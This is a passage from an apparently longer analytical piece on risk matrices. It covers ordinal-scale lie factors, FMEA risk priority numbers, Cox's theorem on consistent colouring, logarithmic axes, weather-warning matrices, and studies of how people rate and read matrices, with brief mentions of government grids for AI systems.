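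The lie factor of 5,935 depends on how the categories are numbered. The formula treats the step from 3 to 4 as a 33% increase, which makes sense only if the scores are quantities, and the ordinal-scale objection is that they aren't. If a matrix's categories go up in factors of ten, changing its labels from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 10, 100 lowers the lie factor to 1, although every risk stays in the same cell. The lie factor therefore measures how wrong people will be if they read the scores as amounts, which they do when they multiply scores but not when they only look up a colour.

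### The risk priority number

Engineers make the same mistake with three scales in failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, a team lists how each part of a product could fail, why, and with what effect. The team can then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deals first with the failures that score highest.

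Suppose a carmaker gives a brake failure a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 2, since inspectors will probably catch it. Multiplying these gives a risk priority number of 40. Door trim that scratches easily scores 2, 5 and 6, which gives 60, so the team fixes the trim first. If each scale instead doubled at every step, from 1 to 512, the brake failure would score 2,048 and the trim 1,024.

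The three scores can be combined in 1,000 ways, but as the trade magazine Quality Digest points out, multiplying them produces only 120 different numbers, and up to 24 combinations share the same number. There are also large gaps between some of the numbers. The three highest are 1,000, 900 and 810, so a difference of 90 or 100 points may be the smallest step available. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

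Krisper also objects that the severity scale ranks annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions and safety failures in a single order from 1 to 10, though these are different kinds of harm. Krisper's second objection is to counting a hazard as a smaller risk just because somebody can detect it. Detection does reduce risk, since a cracked brake disc that an inspector catches never reaches a driver. On this reading, though, the detection score stands for the probability that a defect goes undetected. The carmaker would do better to estimate that probability directly, because probabilities, unlike scores from 1 to 10, can be multiplied.

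IEC 31010 nevertheless includes the risk priority number as an example of a risk index, a formula that combines scores from ordinal scales. To address the contradiction, it asks users to test any such formula on a system they already understand well. This is a reasonable defence, because a formula that keeps picking out the parts that later fail is useful whatever its mathematical standing. A factory that makes thousands of brake discs can check whether its formula does this, but the test requires a record of failures. IEC 31010 says that the results can be meaningless without one, and it advises an openly qualitative method when nobody knows the underlying system well. An agency that multiplies scores for a new AI system is usually in that position.

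### Colouring the cells without arithmetic

A matrix doesn't need numbers. The committee that designs it can rate each cell directly, as the US Department of Defense did in its first example grid. A British defence standard reprinted by the Ministry of Defence gives each cell a letter from A, the worst, to D. Remote catastrophes, occasional critical accidents and frequent negligible ones all get a B. Relabelling can't change this ranking, because there are no scores to relabel. The American and German car industry bodies moved in this direction too, with a 2019 handbook that offers action priority as an alternative to the risk priority number. Action priority gives severity the most weight and detection the least.

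Talbot defends matrices along these lines, arguing that they are meant to show relative priority, not to provide mathematically precise data. A risk on the "High" or "Top 10" list, Talbot says, needs attention whether it comes third or fourth. That's fair for third and fourth place, but it doesn't help when numbering the scale the other way moves a blowout from last place to first. The defence therefore works only for matrices that don't multiply scores.

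Leaving out multiplication has drawbacks. The committee has to say openly that an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent minor mishap deserve the same letter, and then defend that judgement. This is arguably an improvement, since people who multiply scores make the same judgement without noticing. The other drawbacks are harder to accept. The boundaries matter as much as before, so a small change in an estimate near a boundary can still turn a B into an A. Four letters also leave many risks tied. Letters can't be added or subtracted either, so IEC 31010 allows only general statements about how much a safeguard has lowered a risk rated this way. These problems matter little when deciding which manager should look at a risk, but they matter a great deal when dividing a safety budget.

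When Bratvold presented the drilling results at a conference in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that risk management is important and asked, "why should the goal be to keep it simple?" Simplicity matters more than his answer suggests, particularly in a meeting where half the people aren't engineers. But a coloured grid is just as simple without the multiplication, so the practitioners' reply doesn't justify multiplying the scores.

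### Adding logarithmic labels

Arithmetic on labels is valid when the labels correspond to real magnitudes. If each category on both axes is ten times the one below, the labels work as logarithms, and adding the two labels gives the logarithm of the expected loss, apart from a constant. The International Maritime Organization does this in an example matrix that the UK Ministry of Defence reprints, where users add a frequency index from 1 to 7 to a severity index from 1 to 4.

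If the hospital's categories went up in factors of ten, its outage would score 2 + 3 = 5 and its fire 1 + 5 = 6, which makes the fire roughly ten times the bigger risk. Multiplying the labels ranks the outage first, because it multiplies two logarithms, a quantity that has no useful meaning here. This is awkward for the usual practice. The drafters of IEC 31010 recommend that each step on a scale generally be ten times the last, and anyone who follows their advice and then multiplies labels of 1 to 5 will tend to underrate rare disasters. (Sums that differ by only one can still be in the wrong order, but that is a fault of the grid's shape and not of the addition.)

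Using such labels requires knowing how many times worse each category is than the one below. This is easy to work out for deaths or dollars but very hard for damage to public confidence, and naming two categories "moderate" and "major" doesn't establish how many times worse the second is. The steps between categories also have to be equal. In the American military grid, the "occasional" category covers a factor of ten in probability and the "remote" category a factor of a thousand, so adding labels there would give wrong results.

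The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 shows how hard it can be to make steps equal. Engineers add up ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, which Krisper describes as logarithmic. A sum of 7 puts a system at level A, the least demanding of four safety levels, and a sum of 10 puts it at level D. But one exposure rank is for situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next is for those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It's unclear where one rank ends and the next begins, let alone whether the step between them is the same size as the others. A lot of money can depend on which rank engineers choose, because Krisper says a drop from level D to level C halves the development work.

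Logarithmic categories also suit rare disasters better than the everyday failures that most agencies deal with. Probability stops at 100%, so a tenfold scale puts everything from 10% to near certainty in its top category. The British AI toolkit has the opposite problem. It puts everything below 5% in its bottom category, which makes it worse than a tenfold scale for comparing rare disasters.

Adding the labels also commits the user to ranking by expected loss. On the maritime matrix, a frequent minor accident scores 7 + 1 = 8, and so does a catastrophic one with a frequency index of 4. Someone who shares Kaplan and Garrick's view that a rare disaster is not the same as a frequent nuisance will want to give severity extra weight. IEC 31010 permits this but advises care, and someone also has to choose the weight.

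A team that can say how many times worse each category is than the one below it can usually plot its risks on a continuous scale instead of using categories. The best remaining reason to keep the categories is that the team trusts its estimates only to within a factor of ten.

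## Why a grid can rank risks in the wrong order

Even a committee that colours the cells by hand, without multiplying labels, will put some risks in the wrong order. An equal-risk curve slopes downwards, because a less likely accident has to be more severe to count as the same risk, but the sides of a cell are horizontal or vertical. The border between yellow and red therefore can't follow an equal-risk curve, and some risks end up on the wrong side of it.

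Cox turned this observation into a mathematical argument in 2008. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on a project management blog, explains the argument step by step. In the post, both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal categories, and the size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. Some of the conclusions depend heavily on these choices, while others hardly depend on them.

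### Range compression and the 10% estimate

Range compression means giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes. In a two-by-two grid with each axis split at 0.5, the bottom left cell is low, the top right cell is high and the other two are medium. Risks of 0.0001 and 0.24 can both be rated low. When Vatanpour and colleagues used real data to place infections from blood transfusions on a matrix, the infections rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3 in frequency times severity, a thousandfold difference.

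Cox estimates that typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The estimate counts only the pairs whose ratings guarantee the right order, so it does not mean that matrices get the rest wrong.

The two-by-two grid ranks many more pairs of risks correctly than it is guaranteed to. Suppose that probability and severity are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Probability times severity is above 0.25 for every high risk and below 0.25 for every low risk, so the grid always ranks a high risk and a low risk correctly. Only one pair in eight consists of a high risk and a low one. But a medium risk is also bigger than a low one 83% of the time, and a high risk is bigger than a medium one 98% of the time. Altogether, the grid puts 58% of pairs in the right order and 5% in the wrong order, and ties the rest.

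Under these assumptions, the main fault of a coarse grid is that it often doesn't rank one risk above the other. Wrong rankings are fairly rare, but when one risk is rated medium and the other low, nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the order is wrong.

### Three requirements for a consistent grid

Since no grid can order every pair correctly, Cox asks what a reasonable user should insist on, and proposes three requirements.

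*Weak consistency* means that every risk in a red cell is bigger than every risk in a green cell. It demands nothing about yellow.

*Betweenness* means that a small change in the estimates can't move a risk straight from green to red. More exactly, any line that rises in both probability and severity from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another colour.

*Consistent colouring* is based on the idea that equal risks should get equal colours. This is impossible because the equal-risk curves slope, so Cox requires it only for the red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. A cell is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell. A cell may have an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or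 contains both risks larger than some red ones and risks smaller than some green ones.

Weak consistency alone rules out many grids, because it implies that a red cell and a green cell can never share an edge. Suppose a vertical edge at severity 0.5, running from probability 0.6 to 0.8, has a green cell on its left and a red cell on its right. A risk just inside the green cell near the top of the edge could have a probability of 0.79 and a severity of 0.49, giving a product of about 0.39. A risk just inside the red cell near the bottom could have a probability of 0.61 and a severity of 0.51, giving about 0.31. The green risk is bigger, which contradicts weak consistency. The same contradiction arises at any edge between a red cell and a green cell, vertical or horizontal, because risk grows along the edge while the colours on either side stay the same.

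Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left column. The bottom row includes probabilities down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains risks close to zero. If that cell were red, some green risk elsewhere would be larger than some of the risks in it. The matrix therefore needs at least three colours, because with only red and green, a red cell would have to border a green one.

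### The one colouring that passes

Cox's theorem states what follows from all three requirements together. Every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or the second row may be red. For a three-colour grid of three by three or four by four, this leaves exactly one colouring. In the three-by-three grid, the top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow. This is the four-by-four grid, with the range of risks that each cell contains:

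| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green (0–0.25) | Yellow (0.19–0.50) | Red (0.38–0.75) | Red (0.56–1) |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green (0–0.19) | Yellow (0.13–0.38) | Red (0.25–0.56) | Red (0.38–0.75) |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green (0–0.13) | Yellow (0.06–0.25) | Yellow (0.13–0.38) | Yellow (0.19–0.50) |
| 0–0.25 | Green (0–0.06) | Green (0–0.13) | Green (0–0.19) | Green (0–0.25) |

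Green risks are all at or below 0.25, and red risks are all at or above it. The cell that runs from 0.06 to 0.25 must be yellow because of betweenness. Its risks are small enough for green, but a green cell there would touch a red cell at the corner, and a rising line could pass from green to red without crossing another colour. Larger grids allow slightly more choice. Cox allows two colourings for a five-by-five grid, and Krisper reproduces one in which 17 of the 25 cells are green.

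Real matrices often break these rules. JPT describes petroleum matrices in which some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones.

But following the rules also has odd results. In the bottom right cell of the four-by-four grid, a 24% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is green, like a tiny chance of a trivial one. On the three-by-three grid, even a 33% chance of the worst outcome is green. Safety engineers would not accept that risk of an explosion. The Australian Government's grid for AI systems rates a rare but severe harm as medium, which seems more sensible, although it breaks the theorem's rules. This suggests that equal-width categories are a bad choice for rare disasters, not that everyone should recolour their matrices to follow the rules.

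The permitted grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. A risk with a probability of 0.24 and a severity of 0.95 has a product of 0.23 and is green, while one with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 0.3 has a product of 0.09 and is yellow. Weak consistency guarantees only that red risks are larger than green ones, so a user who works from red to yellow to green will still deal with some smaller risks before larger ones.

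### Two fuel leaks

Cox's best-known example of a ranking reversal uses the American military standard MIL-STD-882C, and Krisper repeats it with the standard's high, medium and low grid. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category. The first leak gets a medium rating because an ounce is a negligible spill, while the second gets a high rating because ten pounds is marginal or even critical. But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

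This grid passes both of the tests that follow from weak consistency, because no high cell shares an edge with a low one or lies in the bottom row or the negligible column. It fails betweenness because some high and low cells touch at a corner. The grid ranks the two leaks in the wrong order because of range compression on the frequency axis. One leak happens 840 times as often as the other, but both fall in the "frequent" category, which has no upper limit, so their order depends only on severity.

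There are two ways to defend the grid. One is to treat a week's leakage as the event, so that the analyst compares 52.5 pounds with 10 and gets the order right. But the standard leaves the choice of unit to the analyst, so the rating can depend on whether the analyst thinks in hours or weeks, which makes it less trustworthy. The better defence is that pounds of fuel may be the wrong measure of harm, since an ounce might evaporate from the tarmac while ten pounds run into a drain. If the harm from a spill grows with the square of its size, the small leak scores 840 × (1/16)², or about 3, and the large one scores 10², or 100, so the grid's order was right. The example therefore shows a reversal only if the total amount of fuel is what matters.

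### When severe risks are rare

Cox concludes that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe risks tend to be less likely.

On the two-by-two grid, every risk rated low can be larger than every risk rated medium. Suppose that all the risks lie on the line p = 0.75 − c, where p is probability and c is severity. A risk is low when both p and c are under 0.5, which happens when c is between 0.25 and 0.5. Its size, p × c, is 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.141 in the middle of that range and falls to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at either end. Everywhere else on the line the risk is medium, because either p or c is above 0.5. The other factor is then below 0.25, and the product is always under 0.125. For instance, a risk with a severity of 0.7 has a probability of 0.05, so its size is 0.035.

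If the risks are spread evenly along the line, a third are rated low and two thirds medium. The grid then ranks 44% of pairs in the wrong order and ties the other 56%, so it ranks none correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would rank half correctly on average.

Larger grids can also rank risks in the wrong order. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, fairly objects that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix, and the four-by-four grid above does handle the same line correctly. The risks in the middle of the line are yellow, the rest are green, and every yellow risk is bigger than every green one. But it is easy to find risks that the larger grid misranks. Suppose a register contains some unlikely catastrophes (probability 0.24, severity 0.95), some very likely nuisances (0.95 and 0.24) and a few middling risks (0.3 and 0.3). Multiplying probability by severity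 gives 0.23 for the catastrophes and nuisances, which are green, and 0.09 for the middling risks, which are yellow, so every comparison between the colours is wrong. A better colouring changes which sets of risks are misranked, but there is always some such set.

Negative correlation between probability and severity is probably common. Cox, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), gives the example of a mix of rare disasters and frequent small losses. Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk management itself produces the pattern, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious accidents. Cox says in the same passage that matrices can be very useful when probability and severity rise together. In that case, though, people could rank the risks by severity alone and would hardly need a grid.

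Negative correlation alone isn't enough to cause errors, though. In the blood transfusion data it was a strong −0.81, yet the only errors involved invented data points. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, got a medium rating, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 got a low one. Vatanpour and colleagues advise users to consider the likely correlation before trusting a matrix and, where they have some data, to fit a formula for the risk and look for ratings that disagree with it. This is sensible advice, although people with enough data to fit a formula could use it to rank their risks instead.

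Talbot's other reply is that negatively correlated risks are a challenge for every method, since earthquakes and slippery floors need different kinds of management. They do need different management, and the probability of an earthquake is hard to estimate with any method. But the grid causes the ranking error, because anyone who has the probabilities and severities can multiply them, or plot them on a continuous scale, and rank the expected losses correctly whatever the correlation.

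### Which conclusions survive without the assumptions

The assumption that risks are spread uniformly affects only the percentages, because the proofs about red and green cells do not depend on how the risks are distributed. If most of an organisation's risks cluster in two or three cells, it will have more ties than the figures above indicate.

The argument about shared edges applies to any measure of risk that rises smoothly with both probability and severity, not just their product. Wall objects that ranking by the product assumes a decision maker who is neutral about risk and would regard a certain loss of £1,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million as equally bad. Most people aren't neutral in this way. But someone who weights severity heavily will have differently shaped equal-risk curves that still slope downwards and cut across cells.

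This also answers a defence that Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, made in a comment on the blog Eight to Late. Alleman argued that probability and impact are ranges of possible values and can't be multiplied like single numbers, and that his programme instead defined five levels on each axis in engineering terms. The blog's author agreed, and limited Cox's results to analyses that define risk by a formula. That concedes too much, because if the engineers believe that risk rises smoothly with both factors, a red cell next to a green one contradicts that belief even if they never write down a formula.

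The assumption of equal-width categories matters most, because the rule that the whole bottom row must be green depends on the lowest category starting at zero.

### What logarithmic axes repair

On a logarithmic axis each category covers the same *factor*, such as 0.1% to 1% and then 1% to 10%, instead of the same width. Call the factor k and number the categories on each axis upwards from 1. The i-th probability category runs from a·k^(i−1) up to a·k^i, and the j-th severity category from b·k^(j−1) up to b·k^j, where a and b are the lowest values on the two axes. Multiplying the limits shows that any risk in that cell satisfies

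ab·k^(s−2) ≤ risk < ab·k^s, where s = i + j

The limits depend only on s, the sum of the two ranks, and the first risk is always below ab·k^s. If a second risk's ranks add up to t, and t is at least s + 2, the second risk is at least ab·k^(t−2), which is no smaller than ab·k^s. So when two sums differ by two or more, the risk with the higher sum is always bigger, whatever the correlation between probability and severity.

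The order can still be wrong when the sums differ by one. Suppose k is 10, the top probability category is 10% to 100%, and one severity category is 10 to 100 deaths. An 11% chance of 11 deaths has an expected loss of 1.2 deaths. A 9% chance of 90 deaths has an expected loss of 8.1 deaths, but it ranks lower because its probability falls in the next category down. In such errors, the lower-ranked risk is always less than k times as large as the higher-ranked one. If risks are spread evenly within their cells on the logarithmic scale, only one in 24 pairs whose sums differ by one is ranked in the wrong order.

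On a five-by-five logarithmic grid with risks spread evenly over it, the summed scores guarantee the correct order for 61% of pairs, compared with Cox's estimate of under 10%. Another 14% are tied, and only about 1% are in the wrong order. Most of the improvement comes from keeping all nine possible sums. If a committee reports only three colours instead (2 to 4 green, 5 to 7 yellow, 8 to 10 red), the order is guaranteed for just 12% of pairs.

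Logarithmic axes also remove the strangest result of Cox's theorem, that no cell in the lowest probability row can be red. If that row goes down only to, say, 1 in 100,000 rather than to zero, a severe enough outcome in it can be a bigger risk than anything in a green cell, so its cell can be red.

Range compression remains, but it becomes predictable. If each band covers a factor of k, risks within one cell can differ by a factor of almost k². The UK Ministry of Defence gives this range as hundredfold for bands that cover a factor of ten. Narrower bands reduce the range, but the grid then needs more of them, and its users need better estimates to choose between them.

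All of this requires every category to have a limit at both ends. A category such as "below 1 in a million" includes a chance of 1 in a trillion, so a risk in it may be far smaller than its rank suggests. Similarly, a risk in a top category with no upper limit may be far larger than its rank suggests. The bottom probability category in the British government's AI toolkit has no lower limit, so the guarantee wouldn't cover rare disasters in that category.

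Negative correlation also makes the guarantee less useful, though it still holds. If probability falls roughly in proportion as severity rises, the risks lie along one of the diagonals, their sums are nearly all equal, and the grid leaves most of them tied. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes because they separate risks of very different sizes better than linear ones. But it still calls matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for negatively correlated hazards, in a sentence that Vatanpour and colleagues quote.

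Logarithmic scales are also harder to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear ones. Project managers probably won't do better. Even if a logarithmic grid ranks the risks correctly, its readers may underestimate the step from column 3 to column 4.

### Repairing the matrix

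Cox's 2008 paper advises that matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". It doesn't call for organisations to abandon them. Talbot, who thinks many people cite the paper without having read it, agrees with this advice and argues that most of the faults come from bad design or careless use.

On poor resolution, Talbot also says that a register of several hundred risks usually shrinks to between 30 and 50 once someone merges the overlapping ones, and that in his experience treating the top ten well takes care of most of the next twenty. A shorter list has fewer ties to break, but any particular pair of risks is still just as likely to be in the wrong order, and it matters a great deal which ten risks reach the top.

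Process safety researchers have gone further and tried to redesign the grid. Baybutt (2016), in *Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors*, counts reversals among the most significant flaws of matrices and treats them as a design problem that engineers can address. Primatech, Baybutt's firm, recommends identifying the model of risk that underlies the matrix, then carefully mapping the severity and likelihood levels onto the ratings. Most organisations skip the first step, but a committee that hasn't decided whether to rank risks by expected loss can't check whether its matrix's colours match that ranking.

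Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices in Process Safety*, gives an example of such a matrix. The frequency levels rise in factors of ten, from at most 1 in 100 million a year to at most 1 in 100 a year, and the severity levels range from one death to 1,000. The cells show how much the plant still needs to reduce the risk, in powers of ten. An accident that could kill up to ten people, with a frequency of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, gets a 2, so the engineers must make it a hundred times less likely or less severe. That reduction would move it to a cell marked "tolerable risk".

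Each number is the sum of the two ranks minus five, so anyone can check it, and every cell on the border of what is tolerable has the same upper limit, 0.00001 expected deaths a year. Engineers can see from a 2, but not from a colour, how much more they need to reduce the risk. The ranges of risk covered by neighbouring sums still overlap, however. The table also weights a thousand deaths at once exactly the same as a thousand separate deaths, which many regulators and most of the public would dispute. Baybutt calls the result only an approximate estimate of risk and suggests that more quantitative methods may be worth the effort.

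Even with these repairs, the matrix has no axis for cost, so Cox's objection that its categories are no basis for dividing a budget still applies.

### A matrix for weather warnings

The UK's Met Office and several other weather services use a matrix of likelihood and impact to decide whether to issue a yellow, amber or red warning. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, propose a framework that stops the warning level from falling when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe.

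Ordinary severity categories can make a grid rank a more dangerous forecast below a less dangerous one. Suppose that a service issues no warning when the probability in a column is below 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. The second forecast triggers a yellow warning and the first triggers none, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and could bring a catastrophe. The error arises because the grid divides one hazard among several columns, so that each share falls below the threshold, and it has nothing to do with sloping curves.

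Taggart and Wilke solve this by nesting the categories. In their example for Sydney, the columns are for more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm of rain in a day, so the first column includes everything in the other two. The forecaster marks one cell in every column, and the service issues the highest warning level among the marked cells. The forecast with three 9% chances now has 27% in the first column and 18% in the second, so its warning is at least as high as the other forecast's.

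They also require the left column and the bottom row to carry no warning, as in Cox's theorem, but for a much simpler reason. There is always some chance of severe weather, so if the bottom row reached down to zero likelihood and carried a yellow warning, the warning would be permanent. The Met Office's matrix does have yellow cells there, but in practice its forecasters wait for some definite likelihood before they warn, so the flaw in the matrix does not affect the warnings they issue.

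The framework also gives a reason for where it puts a boundary, which most matrices lack. Let m be the loss from missing an event and f the loss from a false alarm. If the probability of the event is q, staying silent has an expected loss of q·m and warning has an expected loss of (1 − q)·f. Warning has the lower expected loss when q is above f / (f + m). In an invented river town, residents consider a missed minor flood about as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 50%. For a flood that closes the primary school, they consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 25%. For one that cuts off a third of the town, they consider a miss four times as bad, so the threshold is 20%. The residents' judgements may be wrong, but people can question them, which they can't do with a boundary that a committee copied from another company.

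Forecasters can then be given a score, with lower totals being better. At a threshold of 20%, a false alarm adds 0.2 points and a miss adds 0.8. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects to add 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 points by marking a cell above the threshold and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 by marking it below, so honesty is the best strategy. The Sydney forecaster marked "likely" for 100 mm and "possible" for the two heavier amounts. After 136 mm fell, that forecaster scored 0.5 points, while a colleague who had marked "unlikely" throughout would have scored 1.8.

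Cox's criticism still stands. The framework guarantees that the warning level never falls when the forecast gets worse, but not that a red warning in one town represents a bigger expected loss than an orange one in another. Taggart and Wilke think it would suit other kinds of risk management, provided the matrix is an adequate model of the risk. The scoring also needs a steady supply of outcomes, which a weather service has but a chemical plant assessing its explosion risk doesn't.

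## How people fill in and read risk matrices

Even a well-designed risk matrix can mislead if someone puts a risk in the wrong cell, or if a reader, who often wasn't involved in filling it in, misunderstands what the cell means. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is 10%. An engineer who puts the flood in the row for 1–5% has placed it wrongly. If the engineer correctly chooses the next row up, a minister may still misread that row as only slightly worse than the one below, when it represents events five times as likely. A clearer layout can help the minister, but it won't improve the engineer's estimate.

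### Two experiments on reading

The best evidence on how people read risk matrices comes from Sutherland and colleagues, who tested members of the UK public on imaginary floods. In their first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the top right, or a short paragraph. They answered eight easy questions, such as which flood was more likely, and 18 harder ones that depended on understanding how unequal the steps on the scales were. For example, cutting one flood's likelihood from 15% to 3% and another's from 3% to 0.6% moves each down one row, but the first cut removes 12 percentage points and the second only 2.4.

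On the harder questions, people with the standard matrix averaged 7.60 out of 18 and people with the paragraph averaged 7.21, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People with the logarithmic matrix did score higher than those with the paragraph, averaging 7.75, but only by about half a question. Sutherland and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the standard matrix may have a smaller benefit that they missed. Each matrix in their test also showed only one or two risks. A paragraph about forty risks would be much harder to follow, so a matrix might do better in that case.

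The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both halves that each level was five times the one below. The average score rose from 7.61 with the ordinary labels to 10.39 with the new ones, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (the paper's effect size was *f* = 0.41). Some questions asked how many times more likely one flood was than another, and the new labels nearly reveal the answers to these. The gain was still large without those questions (*f* = 0.34).

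Those averages combine people who saw a matrix with people who read a paragraph. With a separate key, the new labels raised scores from 7.60 to 10.32 on the standard matrix and from 7.23 to 10.91 on the paragraph, so they helped people who read the paragraph at least as much as people who saw the matrix. Layout still made some difference, as readers with the new labels averaged only 9.19 when the levels were explained inside the paragraph instead of in a key. On a broader score that included the easy questions, people who saw either kind of matrix answered a little over one more question correctly, out of 24, than people who read text.

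The participants also slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood when both cost the same. In the first experiment, they chose to reduce impact about 55% of the time. If both scales rise fivefold at each level, the two options cut the expected loss equally. None of the layouts changed this preference.

Ministers and agency staff who only occasionally look at a matrix of AI risks probably resemble these participants fairly closely. Specialists may not, since the format made no difference in the first experiment among people who had used matrices before. That group was small, however, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

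The new labels would also be hard to use elsewhere, because they are accurate only if the categories rise by a constant factor, which is doubtful for harms such as lost public confidence. Printing 625 on such a scale would make a guess look like a measurement. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they think the vagueness of words is a greater one.

### Crossing a colour boundary

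Colour can also affect what readers do with a matrix. In randomised experiments, Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) found that people might be tempted to move a risk from one colour to another even when this wasn't the better option. The blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation* reproduces their conclusion.

Suppose the line between orange and yellow is at 5%, and a company can afford only one of two repairs. The first cuts the chance of an accident from 5.5% to 4.5%, which turns it yellow. The second cuts the chance of an equally severe accident from 24% to 6%, which leaves it orange. The second repair removes 18 times as much risk, but only the first changes a colour on the matrix.

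Proto and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and the effect wasn't consistent across levels of impact. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. If that finding is confirmed, training in mathematics won't protect the engineers who use these grids. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

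Inside an organisation, though, it can be rational to prefer a risk reduction that crosses a boundary between ratings. On one of the American military grids, a risk that drops from high to medium goes to a less senior official for approval. A manager who wants approval quickly therefore has a good reason to work on the risks just above that boundary. Removing the colours would not remove this incentive, because it comes from the rules attached to the ratings.

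### Words for probability

People often misplace a risk because the category names are ambiguous. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts who took the phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

How much this matters depends on how the grid divides up probability. On a scale with five categories of 20 percentage points each, 20% and 80% are three categories apart. On the scale in Britain's National Risk Register, they are in neighbouring categories, because the top category covers everything above 25%.

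Words for rare events probably cause more trouble, because the same word can cover very different probabilities. In the American military standard, the example range for "remote" runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Two engineers could both use the word correctly, one for a 1 in 2,000 chance and the other for a 1 in 500,000 chance, and have no reason to notice that their estimates differed by a factor of 250.

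Printing numerical ranges next to the words helps with this, if the ranges are narrow and the raters have some basis for choosing one. Raters also need a way to show uncertainty. The graphical method in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* let healthcare professionals mark a range on both axes. Their answers differed most from their ordinary matrix ratings on probability. The answers also differed between occupational groups, so a hospital's ratings may depend on which profession it asks.

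### Biases in industrial matrices

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's judgements of probability and value depart from the real figures in predictable ways. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, looked for the same distortions in matrices from industry. They found that likelihood ratings clustered towards the middle of the scale, that consequence ratings were systematically too high, and that there was a "diagonal bias" in where the risks fell on the grid.

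Crowding towards the middle would distort the ratings of rare disasters in particular. Suppose a scale has five rows, each representing a likelihood ten times that of the row below. If raters put a disaster that belongs in the bottom row in the middle one, it looks about 100 times as likely as it is. If they also put a common nuisance from the top row there, the grid shows the two as equally likely, although the nuisance is about 10,000 times as likely as the disaster.

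Data from real companies can't fully prove a bias, because nobody knows the correct ratings. People rarely record risks that are trivial or nearly impossible, so a company's matrix would have empty corners even if its staff judged every risk perfectly. Smith and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they derived their hypotheses from earlier psychological research rather than just searching the data for patterns. An experiment with known probabilities would still be more convincing.

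It is similarly unclear why the ratings in Saudi Arabia's worked example are all medium. The raters may have avoided the extremes, or the ratings may just reflect how many of the grid's cells are medium.

### How far raters agree

Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, because you can see that two people rated a risk differently without knowing its true size. Raters who agree may still be wrong, but if they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

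Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, asked 44 safety analysts to rate six risks at an airbag factory, including noise, crushing and being hit by a fork-lift truck. Every analyst got the same descriptions, pictures and videos, with measurements of noise and lighting where relevant. They used four methods: two were simple matrices of likelihood and severity, and two added other factors such as exposure. Five months later, 39 of the analysts repeated the ratings.

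The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement they observed and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Carvalho and Melo treated anything below 0.6 as low. For the final risk level, alpha between different analysts was between 0 and 0.3, so even at best they disagreed 70% as much as they would have by chance. When the researchers compared analysts with their own earlier ratings, alpha was higher, but still only between 0.2 and 0.6.

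If people don't reproduce their own ratings after five months, an organisation can hardly expect them to match a colleague's. A risk can also appear to rise or fall between two reviews when nothing about the factory has changed.

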